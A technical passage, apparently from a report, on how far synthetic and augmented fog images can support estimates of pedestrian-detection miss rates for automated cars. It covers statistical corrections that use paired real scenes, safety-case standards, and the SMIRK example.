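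The first two figures matter because misses tend to come in a row. Suppose that in one zone the software has a 10% chance per step of losing a detected pedestrian and a 30% chance of finding a missed one. In the long run, it detects the pedestrian 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, of the time. With half a second per step, a gap in detection lasts 1.7 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres per hour to travel 23 metres. If the simulator instead drew each detection independently with a 75% chance, the average gap would be only 0.7 seconds, or 9 metres, and the test would be too easy.

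Piazzoni and colleagues built error models for a front camera, for a lidar and for the two combined with radar. They ran each model 500 times in three simulated scenarios. With the camera alone, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. With lidar or all sensors together, it never did. Comparing detection rates alone would not have revealed this problem, because the rates were similar. The camera model placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the planner didn't recognise the danger.

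A car following a slower vehicle came within a metre of it in 61.6% of the camera-only runs. When a pedestrian also crossed, 59.0% of runs had such a close approach, compared with 99.2% when the pedestrian was the only obstacle. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the car driving more slowly because the planner had two obstacles to deal with. The same perception errors can therefore have very different consequences in different traffic.

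Like an augmentation program, an error model contains only what someone chose to include. This one can't produce false detections, so it can't test whether the car would brake for a reflection on a wet road. It treats each object separately, whereas real fog might hide a pedestrian and a cyclist at the same time. It also doesn't account for weather or the type of object, so its pedestrian errors come partly from data on cars and trucks. For zones with no data, it uses the average of the neighbouring zones, so it may miss a dangerous weakness there.

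Piazzoni and colleagues consider such a model valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real perception software. Checking this for a model fitted to real data requires physical tests, which they did not carry out. A weaker check is to compare the size and distribution of the simulated errors with those of the real ones. Either way, a developer needs recordings made in fog to learn what errors fog causes. If the developer fitted the model to artificial fog instead, flaws in that fog would carry over into the simulated errors.

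### How often researchers compare a simulation with reality

Most studies make no direct comparison with real driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and recorded what each used as a reference. In 55 studies, the reference combined a real scene, real sensor data and real vehicle control, and 50 of these included physical experiments. Another 49 used real scenes and sensor data but no vehicle control, so their references couldn't show how perception errors affect driving. In 40 studies, the reference had no scene, sensing or control component, and in 14 it was fully simulated.

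The survey distinguishes four kinds of measure: sensor or perception results, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Of the 61 studies that used more than one kind, only nine used at least three, and three of those used all four. To show that an error in rendered fog matters, researchers would have to trace its effect from the image to the braking and then to the test result. The survey couldn't determine how many studies did this.

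Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same scenarios in simulation and reality and publishing all four combinations of pass and fail. An invented example with 100 scenarios shows why:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 80 | 2 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 8 |

The two tests agree in 88% of scenarios, but the simulation misses 2 of the 10 real failures, and 10 of the 18 failures it reports are false alarms. Other researchers could calculate such figures from the results of both tests, but 188 of the 235 studies reported no public code, data or other material.

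### What practitioners report

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees choose a simulator based on what they want to test. A simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor effects are hard to reproduce. The interviewees use simulation to test many scenarios and dangerous situations, but still rely on physical tests for sensor effects, hardware faults and delays.

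These accounts fit the experiment with the model car, but they can't show how often simulated failures recur on a real vehicle. Song and colleagues did not observe the tests. They relied on the views of nine interviewees, seven of whom came from the researchers' existing contacts.

One interviewee described critical failures that are occasional and hard to reproduce. Such failures make it risky to dismiss a simulated failure as a false alarm after a few clean runs on a track. If a failure occurs in one out of 20 real runs, there is a 77% chance that it won't appear in five runs.

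Another said that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer. A perception model could therefore pass on a workstation and fail in the car, even if every test image were real. The model-car experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because the driving software ran on the same workstation in all four kinds of test.

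## How can a small field sample correct a large synthetic one?

A developer who runs the same scenes in simulation and in reality learns how often the two tests disagree, and can use the paired results to correct a failure rate measured only on synthetic scenes. No general correction factor exists, but a developer can measure the difference for its own model, sensors and conditions.

### Adding the average difference

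*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for combining many machine-learning predictions with a few trusted measurements, for instance in astronomy and ecology. In a perception test, the result on a synthetic scene serves as the prediction.

Suppose a model misses the pedestrian in 12% of 10,000 synthetic fog scenes. The team also has 100 pairs, each made up of a real foggy scene and a synthetic version of it. In these pairs, the model misses 18 real pedestrians and 14 synthetic ones. The team adds the average difference to the large synthetic result:

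12% + (18% − 14%) = 16%

In general, let yᵢ be 1 if the model misses the pedestrian in the real scene of pair i and 0 if it doesn't. Let sᵢ be the same for the synthetic scene of that pair, and s′ⱼ for scene j of the large synthetic set. With n pairs and N other synthetic scenes, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ s′ⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)

The result is lower than the 18% from the real scenes alone because the 100 scenes were probably a little harder than average. The model missed 14% of their synthetic versions, compared with 12% of the large synthetic set.

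Even crude artificial fog doesn't bias this estimate, because the pairs measure its error. It only makes the estimate less precise. (The formula is older than its new name. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.)

### Agreement scene by scene

How much the synthetic scenes help depends on whether the model misses the same pedestrians in both versions. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

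Var(y − s)/n + Var(s′)/N

With 10,000 synthetic scenes the second term is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the differences within the pairs. The table shows three ways 18 real and 14 synthetic misses could overlap. The fourth column gives the number of real scenes needed for an equally precise estimate without synthetic data.

| Missed in both versions | Missed only in the real one | Missed only in the synthetic one | Equivalent real scenes | 95% interval for the miss rate |
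|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0 | 374 | 12.1% to 19.9% |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 124 | 9.2% to 22.8% |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 53 | 5.6% to 26.4% |

The 100 real scenes alone would give an interval from 10.5% to 25.5%. With 14 shared misses, adding the synthetic scenes makes the field sample about as informative as one nearly four times its size, and the team could claim a miss rate below 20%. With 10 shared misses, the gain is modest. Chance alone would produce about two shared misses if results on the two versions were unrelated, so with only two, the team would do better to discard the synthetic results.

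A weight on the synthetic results prevents this last outcome. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related technique called control variates, which multiplies every synthetic result by a factor β. If β is 0, only the real scenes count, and if β is 1, the formula is the one above. With the best β, the variance is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)) · Var(y)

where ρ is the correlation between real and synthetic results over the pairs. In the example with 10 shared misses, ρ is 0.56 and the best β is about 0.62. The estimate becomes 16.8%, and the 100 pairs are worth about 145 real scenes. With 2 shared misses they are worth 100, so nothing is lost.

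By the same formula, the share of real scenes saved can't exceed ρ², even with unlimited synthetic scenes, so halving the field sample requires a correlation of at least 0.71. This correlation is calculated across scenes for a single model, whereas the correlations reported earlier for artificial snow and fog were calculated across models. A fog program that ranks models perfectly could still make each model miss different pedestrians from those it would miss in real fog.

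Luo and colleagues also train a function that predicts the real result from the synthetic one and features of the scene. In fog, these features could include the pedestrian's distance and the visibility. The function can raise the correlation, but the pairs used to train it can't be used again in the estimate. If the team spends 30 of its 100 pairs on training, the correlation has to rise from 0.56 to about 0.72 before the estimate improves.

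### Sixty pairs on a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They had about 120 real objects and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the large synthetic set, they took more than 2,100 other objects from a public library of 3D models. They scored each trial from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success).

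The researchers tested two learned controllers. One had learned only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and the other was a general model adapted to seven objects. The researchers drew 60 pairs at random, calculated a 90% confidence interval, and repeated this 100 times. Then they worked out how many real trials would have given an equally narrow interval without simulation.

| Controller and task | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
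|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| General controller, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| General controller, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

A 25% reduction in real trials means that 60 were enough where 80 would otherwise have been needed. This is useful but small, given that the study required building more than a hundred 3D models and matching the simulated cameras, table and lighting to the real ones.

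The third case is the most relevant to a good perception model. The robot's real scores averaged 0.98, so there were few failures left, and the simulator couldn't predict how they varied. The difference between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did, and adding simulations didn't help.

The extra objects also came from a different source than the paired ones, although the method assumes that both sets are drawn from the same population. With four starting positions, the general controller scored 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library's objects, so the formula lowers the estimate of its real score from 0.83 to about 0.78. This correction is right only if the library represents the objects the robot will meet better than the 120 toys do, and the experiment can't show whether it does.

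Badithela and colleagues prefer their own confidence intervals to the control-variate intervals of Luo and colleagues because their own are valid for any number of pairs. The control-variate intervals rely on a variance estimated from the pairs, which may be too low when there are few of them. In a test where one simulator setting stood in for reality, the control-variate intervals contained the true average less often as the number of simulations grew. This objection matters for a team with only 60 or 100 pairs.

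In the experiment, the researchers simulated 20 positions within a 2-centimetre square for every real starting position and averaged the scores, because a single simulated run predicts a single real run badly. A perception team could similarly simulate 20 fog patterns over the same scene. If the model missed the pedestrian in 7 of them, that miss rate may predict the real result better than one hit or miss. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another study of robot arms, also uses a few paired real runs to calibrate simulated results.

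### Getting the pairs in fog

The method requires a random sample from the target conditions, which is hard to get in fog. If the team records its pairs only in light fog, the correction applies only to light fog. The sample has to include the fog densities, roads and times of day in the operational design domain, in roughly the proportions found there.

Each real scene also needs a synthetic counterpart. To make one by augmentation, the team needs a fog-free recording of the same scene, with the same pedestrian in the same place. This is practically impossible on a public road, because the pedestrian will have gone by the time the fog lifts, but on a test track the team can leave a dummy in position. The alternative is to rebuild every real foggy scene in 3D and render it with computed fog.

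The other 10,000 synthetic scenes have to come from the same process as the twins. If the twins show traffic as it was in fog, but the large set consists of sunny recordings with fog added, the two sets differ systematically. Comparing their miss rates is a rough check for this. With 100 pairs, the twins' miss rate typically varies by about 3 percentage points by chance, so 12% against 14% is within the normal range, but 12% against 25% would suggest that the sets differ systematically.

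Badithela and colleagues describe a cleaner design, in which the team first samples all the scenes, simulates every one, and then picks a few at random for real trials. A team with a track and a fog chamber could do this with written scenario descriptions. The result would apply to the scenarios on the list, and the team would still have to show that the list resembles conditions on the road.

The pairs must also be independent of each other. Suppose the 100 pairs come from 10 foggy mornings, with 10 pairs each, and the differences within a morning correlate at 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, times as large as the formula gives, so the 100 pairs provide only as much information as about 27 independent pairs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates or changing surroundings may also violate independence.

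The team can reuse the pairs for an updated model, unless engineers used them to improve that model or to adjust the artificial fog. If they tuned the fog until the two halves of each pair agreed, the measured difference would be too small, so the estimate could give false confidence.

### Rare failures

Now suppose a much better model misses 1 pedestrian in the 10,000 synthetic scenes and detects everyone in both versions of all 100 pairs. The differences are all zero, so the estimated miss rate stays at 0.01%, and the variance formula gives a margin of plus or minus 0.02%. This appears to support the claim of 1 miss in 10,000.

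One hundred pairs without a disagreement are too few to show that disagreements are rare. By the 3/n bound, the model could still miss the real pedestrian and detect the synthetic one in up to 3% of scenes. To lower this bound to 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 pairs without such a disagreement, which is as many real fog encounters as it would need with no synthetic data.

The method therefore suits failure rates of several percent. It could help a team find out whether a model misses 10% or 20% of pedestrians in dense fog, and perhaps decide whether the car should drive in those conditions.

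### Borrowing the correction from earlier tests

A team with no real fog recordings has no real results to pair with its synthetic ones. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, propose using earlier tests that have both real and synthetic results. In the simplest version, the team subtracts the synthetic result from the real one for each earlier test, sorts the differences, and drops an equal number from each end. It then adds the smallest and largest remaining differences to the new synthetic result to get an estimated range for the real one.

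For a 95% interval, the team needs at least 39 earlier tests, and with exactly 39 it can't drop any. If the differences run from −3 to +9 percentage points and the new synthetic miss rate is 12%, the interval is 9% to 21%. A single earlier test with a difference of +20 points would stretch it to 32%. (For a 90% interval, 19 earlier tests are enough.)

The calculation is valid if the tests are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The new difference is then equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls outside the range of the other 39 is 2 in 40, or 5%.

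Tan and Zrnic tested the idea on opinion surveys and on ratings of AI models. In one experiment, the language model GPT-3.5 imitated respondents to an American election survey, and they estimated 33 average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 3% of the intervals calculated as if the imitated answers were real contained the true average. With a correction based on the survey from four years earlier, 97% of the intervals contained it, but they were typically 30 points wide.

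Weather tests differ from one another more than two rounds of the same survey do. A developer might have earlier results for rain, snow, dusk and other cameras, but artificial snow predicted the ranking of segmentation models far better than artificial fog did, so a correction learned in snow may be wrong in fog. The developer also has no recordings of the new condition because it is rare or dangerous, which may also make it harder to simulate than the recorded conditions, so the missing test can't be treated as a random member of the series.

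Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the tests become less exchangeable, and they let the user give more weight to tests that are similar to the new one. But how much the guarantee weakens depends on real data from the new test, which the team doesn't have. The guarantee also holds only on average over many new tests, so the intervals could regularly be wrong for fog if they were right often enough in other conditions.

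If the team can get even a few real fog scenes, it can calculate one 97.5% interval from them and another from the earlier tests. The overlap between the two is a valid 95% interval, provided that the tests are exchangeable.

### Weighting conditions by their frequency

To get an overall miss rate, the team weights the corrected rate for each condition by its share of pedestrian encounters. This invented example includes 95% margins:

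| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.2% ± 0.1 | 0.180% ± 0.090 |
| Rain | 9.5% | 1.0% ± 0.5 | 0.095% ± 0.048 |
| Fog | 0.5% | 16% ± 6.8 | 0.080% ± 0.034 |

The overall miss rate is about 0.36%, plus or minus 0.11 percentage points. Fog accounts for 0.5% of the encounters and 23% of the misses, yet its miss rate adds the least uncertainty to the total. A team that wants a more precise overall figure should therefore test more in clear weather, where each test also costs the least. More pairs in fog would improve only the estimate of the miss rate in fog, which the overall figure does not show.

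The shares can matter more than the miss rates. If fog made up 1% of encounters instead of 0.5%, the overall miss rate would rise to about 0.43%, a larger change than the margin for fog in the table. The shares must be based on encounters rather than hours of weather, because fewer people may walk in fog.

A team can instead build the right proportions into the test set. *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* (Jöckel and Kläs, 2019) presents a framework that augments images according to the context in which the model will work. The framework distinguishes changes to the object, its surroundings and the sensor, and it uses conditional probabilities (the probability of one effect given another). The paper illustrates the framework with the recognition of German traffic signs.

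Joint frequencies matter because many effects occur together. Suppose it rains in 10% of recordings, and drops cover part of the lens in 80% of those and in no others. Then 8% of the test images should show both rain and drops. A program that draws the two effects independently, at their correct overall frequencies of 10% and 8%, would combine them in only 0.8% of images, and most of its images with drops would show no rain.

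A test set in natural proportions is inefficient for finding failures in rare conditions. If fog appears in 0.5% of field images, only 50 of 10,000 test images would show it. It is usually better to generate many images of each rare condition and then weight the results by how often that condition occurs in the field. Neither approach corrects for synthetic images being easier or harder than field images, so the correction estimated from paired field and synthetic images has to be applied first, separately for each condition.

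### Recording misses and false detections separately

A single count of errors can hide the difference that the pairs are meant to measure. Suppose a model makes 18 misses and 6 false detections on the real scenes of 100 pairs, and 14 misses and 10 false detections on the synthetic ones. The synthetic scenes produce too few misses and too many false detections, but both totals are 24, so a team that recorded only total errors would conclude that no correction was needed. The generated images of road debris in the drone study also produced too many false detections.

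The same problem affects data from real operation. Salako and Muhammad study it with conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a complete set of probabilities for how reliable the software might be and updates them with the test data. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the software meets its target. The assessor then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits these beliefs, updates each with the test data, and reports the lowest resulting confidence.

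Their example is a monitor that decides whether an automated car may carry out its next manoeuvre. It can fail by missing a hazard or by intervening needlessly. Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, however, an assessor who knows the kind of failure may need about 10 trillion further correct decisions to return to 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed.

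The assessor with less information is satisfied sooner because a log that records only "failure" hides which kind occurred. A reliable monitor might fail almost exclusively in one way, for instance by intervening needlessly. If an assessor who sees the kind of failure can't rule this out, a single missed hazard is strong evidence that the monitor is unreliable. In the most cautious case, where this assessor has no separate lower limit for either kind of failure, no number of further correct decisions restores confidence.

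These figures are illustrative. The example's target is a failure probability of about 1 in 9 billion, far beyond what any perception test could support. The main analysis also treats decisions as independent, and a less cautious assessor would see a smaller difference between the two logs. But the argument doesn't depend on the size of the target, and it applies equally to a perception model that can miss a pedestrian or report one who isn't there.

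If the log doesn't record which kind each failure was, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest value. With two failures, for example, both could be missed hazards, both could be needless interventions, or there could be one of each. In the most cautious case the lowest value is zero, and the team has to classify the failures from the recordings before it can claim anything from them.

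## What may a safety argument claim from each source of test inputs?

Even a carefully corrected miss rate doesn't settle whether a car may drive in fog. The developer still has to explain to a safety assessor or an approval authority why the number applies to the road. It does this in a safety argument, a structured set of claims and evidence that the system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain. (Engineers also call this a safety case or an assurance case.)

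A safety argument based on field recordings must show that the recordings resemble the fog the car will meet and that their labels are correct. One based on artificial fog must also show that the results carry over to real fog.

### How an argument connects evidence to a claim

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method that makes such extra claims visible. One of its reasoning steps, substitution, replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one. A test team makes a substitution when it replaces "the model rarely misses pedestrians in real fog" with "the model rarely misses pedestrians in our artificial fog". The step needs a side claim to justify it, in this case that results in real and artificial fog agree closely enough.

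The method also requires the team to look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim or step might be wrong. For example, "The artificial fog leaves out drops on the lens" is a defeater for the substitution. The team must refute it with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, list known problems with machine learning and break each into requirements with a yes-or-no answer. For a driverless train, "lack of robustness" leads to requirements about fog and heavy rain. They also list "problems with synthetic data", but as a risk for systems trained on such data. A team that trains on real images and tests on synthetic ones faces a similar risk and should keep the entry. It could require that miss rates on real and augmented versions of the same scenes differ by no more than two percentage points.

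Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed limits for a single component can create false confidence, because the component's effect on the whole system may be unclear. They want experts in safety, machine learning and the application to judge the evidence together.

### Standards for test data and simulation

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera model misses a pedestrian in fog. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know them and whether they can cause hazardous behaviour, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. Developers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

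According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), clause 7 of the standard covers the search for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, clause 10 covers tests in known scenarios, and clause 11 covers tests in unknown ones. Developers can use simulation and randomised scenarios for the clause 11 tests.

Augmentation is well suited to known scenarios. Once a team knows that fog at dusk hides pedestrians, it can make thousands of images of that scenario. Augmentation is less useful for unknown scenarios. Random combinations of conditions may reveal that fog, low sun and a pale coat are worse together than anyone expected, but they can't reveal a condition that nobody has modelled. Synthetic images also can't show how likely the car is to meet unknown hazardous scenarios, an estimate that *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson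 and colleagues, 2022) describes as part of the validation process.

A developer has to work out a limit such as 1 miss in 10,000, because ISO 21448 doesn't specify one. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW argued for the safety of its first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in limited conditions while the driver looks away. According to the paper, the standard suggests deriving each component's required performance for such systems from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, but is vague about how to do it.

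The required miss rate depends on field data about how often the car meets pedestrians, even if every test image is artificial. Suppose the acceptable risk in fog is one collision with a pedestrian per 100 million kilometres, the car meets a pedestrian in its path every 10,000 kilometres, and every miss causes a collision. The car then meets 10,000 pedestrians in 100 million kilometres and may miss one of them. If it met pedestrians ten times as often, it could miss only one in 100,000.

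The document on machine learning in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document, not a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety claim. ISO's August 2024 draft has a separate clause on data. The published edition has been marked for revision since February 2026, according to the document's record. Werling and colleagues point out that the specification assumes somebody has already derived the performance requirements from the acceptable risk.

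Accounts differ on whether ISO/PAS 8800 requires synthetic test cases. Hodge and colleagues write that developers must generate synthetic edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model. In the same passage, they call the document strictly non-prescriptive about methods, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. ISO's public summary doesn't mention the requirement, but a summary could easily omit it, so a developer should rely on the wording of the clauses.

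UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. It does not prescribe a test method or number of miles, but it requires developers to justify the tools and data behind their evidence, including any simulator. They also have to define indicators that show during operation whether the safety case and its claims still hold. For fog, a developer could count how often the lidar detects a pedestrian that the camera model missed. If this happens more often than the safety case assumed, the developer has to revise the argument.

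Developers use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to build a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the model and its deployment in the complete system. Developers keep separate data sets for development, internal tests and verification. The verification data must not influence training.

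Augmentation can break the separation between training and test data even when no one copies an image. If the test team adds fog to clear recordings that the training team used, the test contains streets and pedestrians the model was trained on. The separation is also weaker if both teams use the same fog program, even on different recordings. An independent test needs recordings not used in training and preferably a different method of generating the fog.

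### How a manufacturer shows that a simulator is credible

In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new type of car, which means that an authority has confirmed that the type meets the rules. For fully automated vehicles, these rules include Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which came into force in September 2022 and originally applied only to small series. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence has to show that its chain of simulation tools is credible. The regulation lists five properties, to which the table adds invented examples for fog:

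| Property | What the manufacturer has to show | Example for a fog test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do and which risks its use brings | It fades distant objects but draws no drops on the lens |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces measured data | The model misses similar shares of pedestrians in real and simulated fog |
| Correctness | How sound its data and algorithms are | The program computes the right share of light at 40 metres |
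| Usability | What training its users need and how the company manages its use | Trained staff record every version and setting |
| Fitness for purpose | How suitable it is for the system and its operational design domain | It covers every level of visibility in which the car may drive |

An augmentation program can have correct code and still produce inaccurate images. For example, it may apply the fog formula correctly but produce images that are too easy for the perception model, because the formula ignores the camera's noise. Checking the code can't reveal this, so the manufacturer needs measurements from a real camera.

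Evidence that a source of test inputs is suitable for one purpose also doesn't show that it is suitable for another. In the experiment with the model car, for instance, accurate braking distances would not have revealed that the simulated lidar data were too clean.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, allows simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road. The manufacturer must show that the simulation tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the physical tests that the regulation lists.

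The UN forum for vehicle regulations also scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. A manufacturer applying for approval in late 2026 should check the final text, the date from which it applies and any amendments to the EU regulation.

Such rules are compatible with the conclusion of Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. They value simulation because developers can create dangerous situations without endangering anyone, but they consider real-world validation necessary for approval. They recommend moving gradually from simulation to the road, improving both the simulator and the system along the way.

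### SMIRK, a safety case built on simulated data

Most safety cases for cars are confidential. Borg and colleagues published a complete one for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a commercial driving simulator. They followed the AMLAS method and produced all 34 documents and other items it requires.

A radar first scans for objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the detector YOLOv5 checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then compares the area around the object with the training images. This is meant to stop the car from braking for something unfamiliar, such as a traffic cone. If the object passes this check and a few plausibility rules, the car brakes.

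The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a country road with clear markings, in clear daylight and with clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 images that it had never seen. The table shows results on these images with and without the anomaly detector:

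| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed pedestrian, up to 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images, up to 80 m | 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Groups of five images with at least two misses, up to 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly detector brings the false detections below the limit, but it also rejects real pedestrians. The limit in the last row is doubtful because the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-image groups, while the table of results uses 3%. SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

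These images show only three human figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The anomaly detector adds 2,762 misses, 2,546 of them for the construction worker. In his work clothes, he may have looked too different from the three figures in the training data. His miss rate of 3.8% is still below 7%, but once SMIRK has rejected an object, it treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. A single wrong rejection could therefore prevent the car from braking at all. This didn't happen in the four main driving tests with the worker, but four tests are far too few to rule it out.

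The driving tests included 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of values for variables such as distance, speed and walking direction. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres from the car, too close for braking to prevent a collision. SMIRK also passed 13 tests with simple shapes such as cubes and cones, for which it was not supposed to brake, and further tests with slightly changed values.

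The safety case for SMIRK includes the claim that the test platform represents the operational platform. This is true almost by definition, because SMIRK operates only in the simulator. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The argument therefore shows how to organise the evidence for a learned component, but it does not address whether simulated results carry over to a real road.

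For a real car, Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to stay largely the same and the data and deployment stages to change most. The requirements would still need a better basis, because the team took its accuracy limit of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance instead of deriving it from an acceptable number of collisions.

The developer would also need recordings from the car's own camera and radar on country roads, with signs, animals, oncoming traffic and groups of people. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so their low rate of false detections is weak evidence of the rate at a real roadside. Every simulated pedestrian also has the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests.

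### Six sources of test inputs compared

The table compares augmentation with the alternatives. The last three rows show how well each source supports the three uses of a test.

| | Augmentation | Rendered data | Generated data | Benchmark datasets | Test track | Road recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor realism | Real recording with modelled changes | Modelled or reconstructed | Learned appearance, physics not guaranteed | Real, but from other sensors | Real sensors, artificial weather | Real |
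| Control | Weather and added objects | Almost everything | Rough | Choice of recordings | Scene and, within limits, weather | Choice of route and time |
| Rare cases | Many, if modelled | Many, if modelled | Many, some implausible | Few, unless selected | Few, staged | Few, slow to collect |
| Label reliability | Old label may no longer fit | Exact, but may include invisible objects | Needs human checks | Human errors | High, if positions are measured | Human errors, worst in dense fog |
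| Representative frequency | No | No | No | Only for the places and times recorded | No | Yes, with suitable sampling |
| Independence from training data | Needs unused recordings | Needs unused scenes | Hard to establish | Uncertain for public images | Yes, if kept separate | Yes, if kept separate |
| Failure finding | Good, with real confirmation | Good, with real confirmation | Useful, with real confirmation | Good for recorded conditions | Good for staged scenes | Good, but slow |
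| Model comparison | After a check on real data | After a check on real data | Clear differences only, after a check | Good with similar sensors | Good for staged scenes | Best |
| Rate estimation | Only with field correction | Only with field correction | Only with field correction | Only for conditions like those recorded | Only for staged scenes | Yes, with enough independent encounters |

The wording of a claim should reflect the source of the test inputs. A developer that uses augmented images may claim that it searched for failures in modelled fog, confirmed them on real images and repaired them. Rendered scenes allow it to add that the search covered positions and manoeuvres its fleet had never recorded. Images from a generative model can support the claim that the search included unusual objects, provided people checked the images and labels.

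A benchmark dataset can support a claim about the model's accuracy on the streets and with the sensors used to record it. A test-track result can support the claim that the installed system detected a dummy in fog that the engineers produced. Only road recordings can directly support a claim about how often the model fails in operation, and only if the sample represents that operation. Recordings made only on sunny weekends, for example, are realistic but provide no evidence about failures in fog or on weekdays.

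Sources can also share a weakness, which makes agreement between them less convincing. Augmented images and a 3D scene may use the same fog formula. If a model passes both tests, both results then depend on the same assumption about how fog scatters light. A fog chamber is a better second source because its droplets scatter real light, although they may differ in size from those in natural fog.

### An argument for pedestrian detection in fog

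Suppose a developer wants its car to drive at up to 50 kilometres per hour in fog with a visibility of 50 to 200 metres. The car needs about 28 metres to stop, so the camera model must detect a pedestrian in the car's path from at least 30 metres away. The developer claims that the model fails to do so for at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000.

| Step in the argument | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the goal concrete | "Safe in fog" means at most 1 miss in 10,000 at 30 metres | Acceptable risk, traffic data and braking calculation |
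| Divide the claim | The limit holds separately in light, medium and dense fog | Operational design domain and list of triggering conditions |
| Check the images | The labels are correct and the fog has the stated density | Human checks of a sample and a calculation of the light that arrives |
| Calculate the miss rate | The model meets the limit in artificial fog | 30,000 independent encounters at each density without a miss |
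| Substitute artificial for real fog | The results carry over to operation | Recordings from real fog |

Augmentation is very useful for the first four steps. The 30-metre rule makes the labels meaningful, because when visibility is 50 metres, about 17% of the light from a pedestrian 30 metres away still reaches the camera. The developer can apply all three densities to the same 30,000 clear encounters to get 90,000 tests without new recordings.

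Tests on augmented images alone can't justify using those images in place of field data. If a program that simulates fog leaves out drops on the lens, they will be missing from every image it produces, and more tests on those images won't show whether the omission matters. The developer needs images taken in real fog to find out.

If there are only the 100 pairs from the earlier example, with no misses in either version, the whole argument supports a miss rate of about 3%, even though the calculation for artificial fog gave 0.01%. Adding more augmented images would lower the 0.01% figure but leave the overall figure at about 3%.

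Using several sensors might reduce the burden on the camera model. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example in which the car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect them. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the combined system has an estimated miss rate of 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

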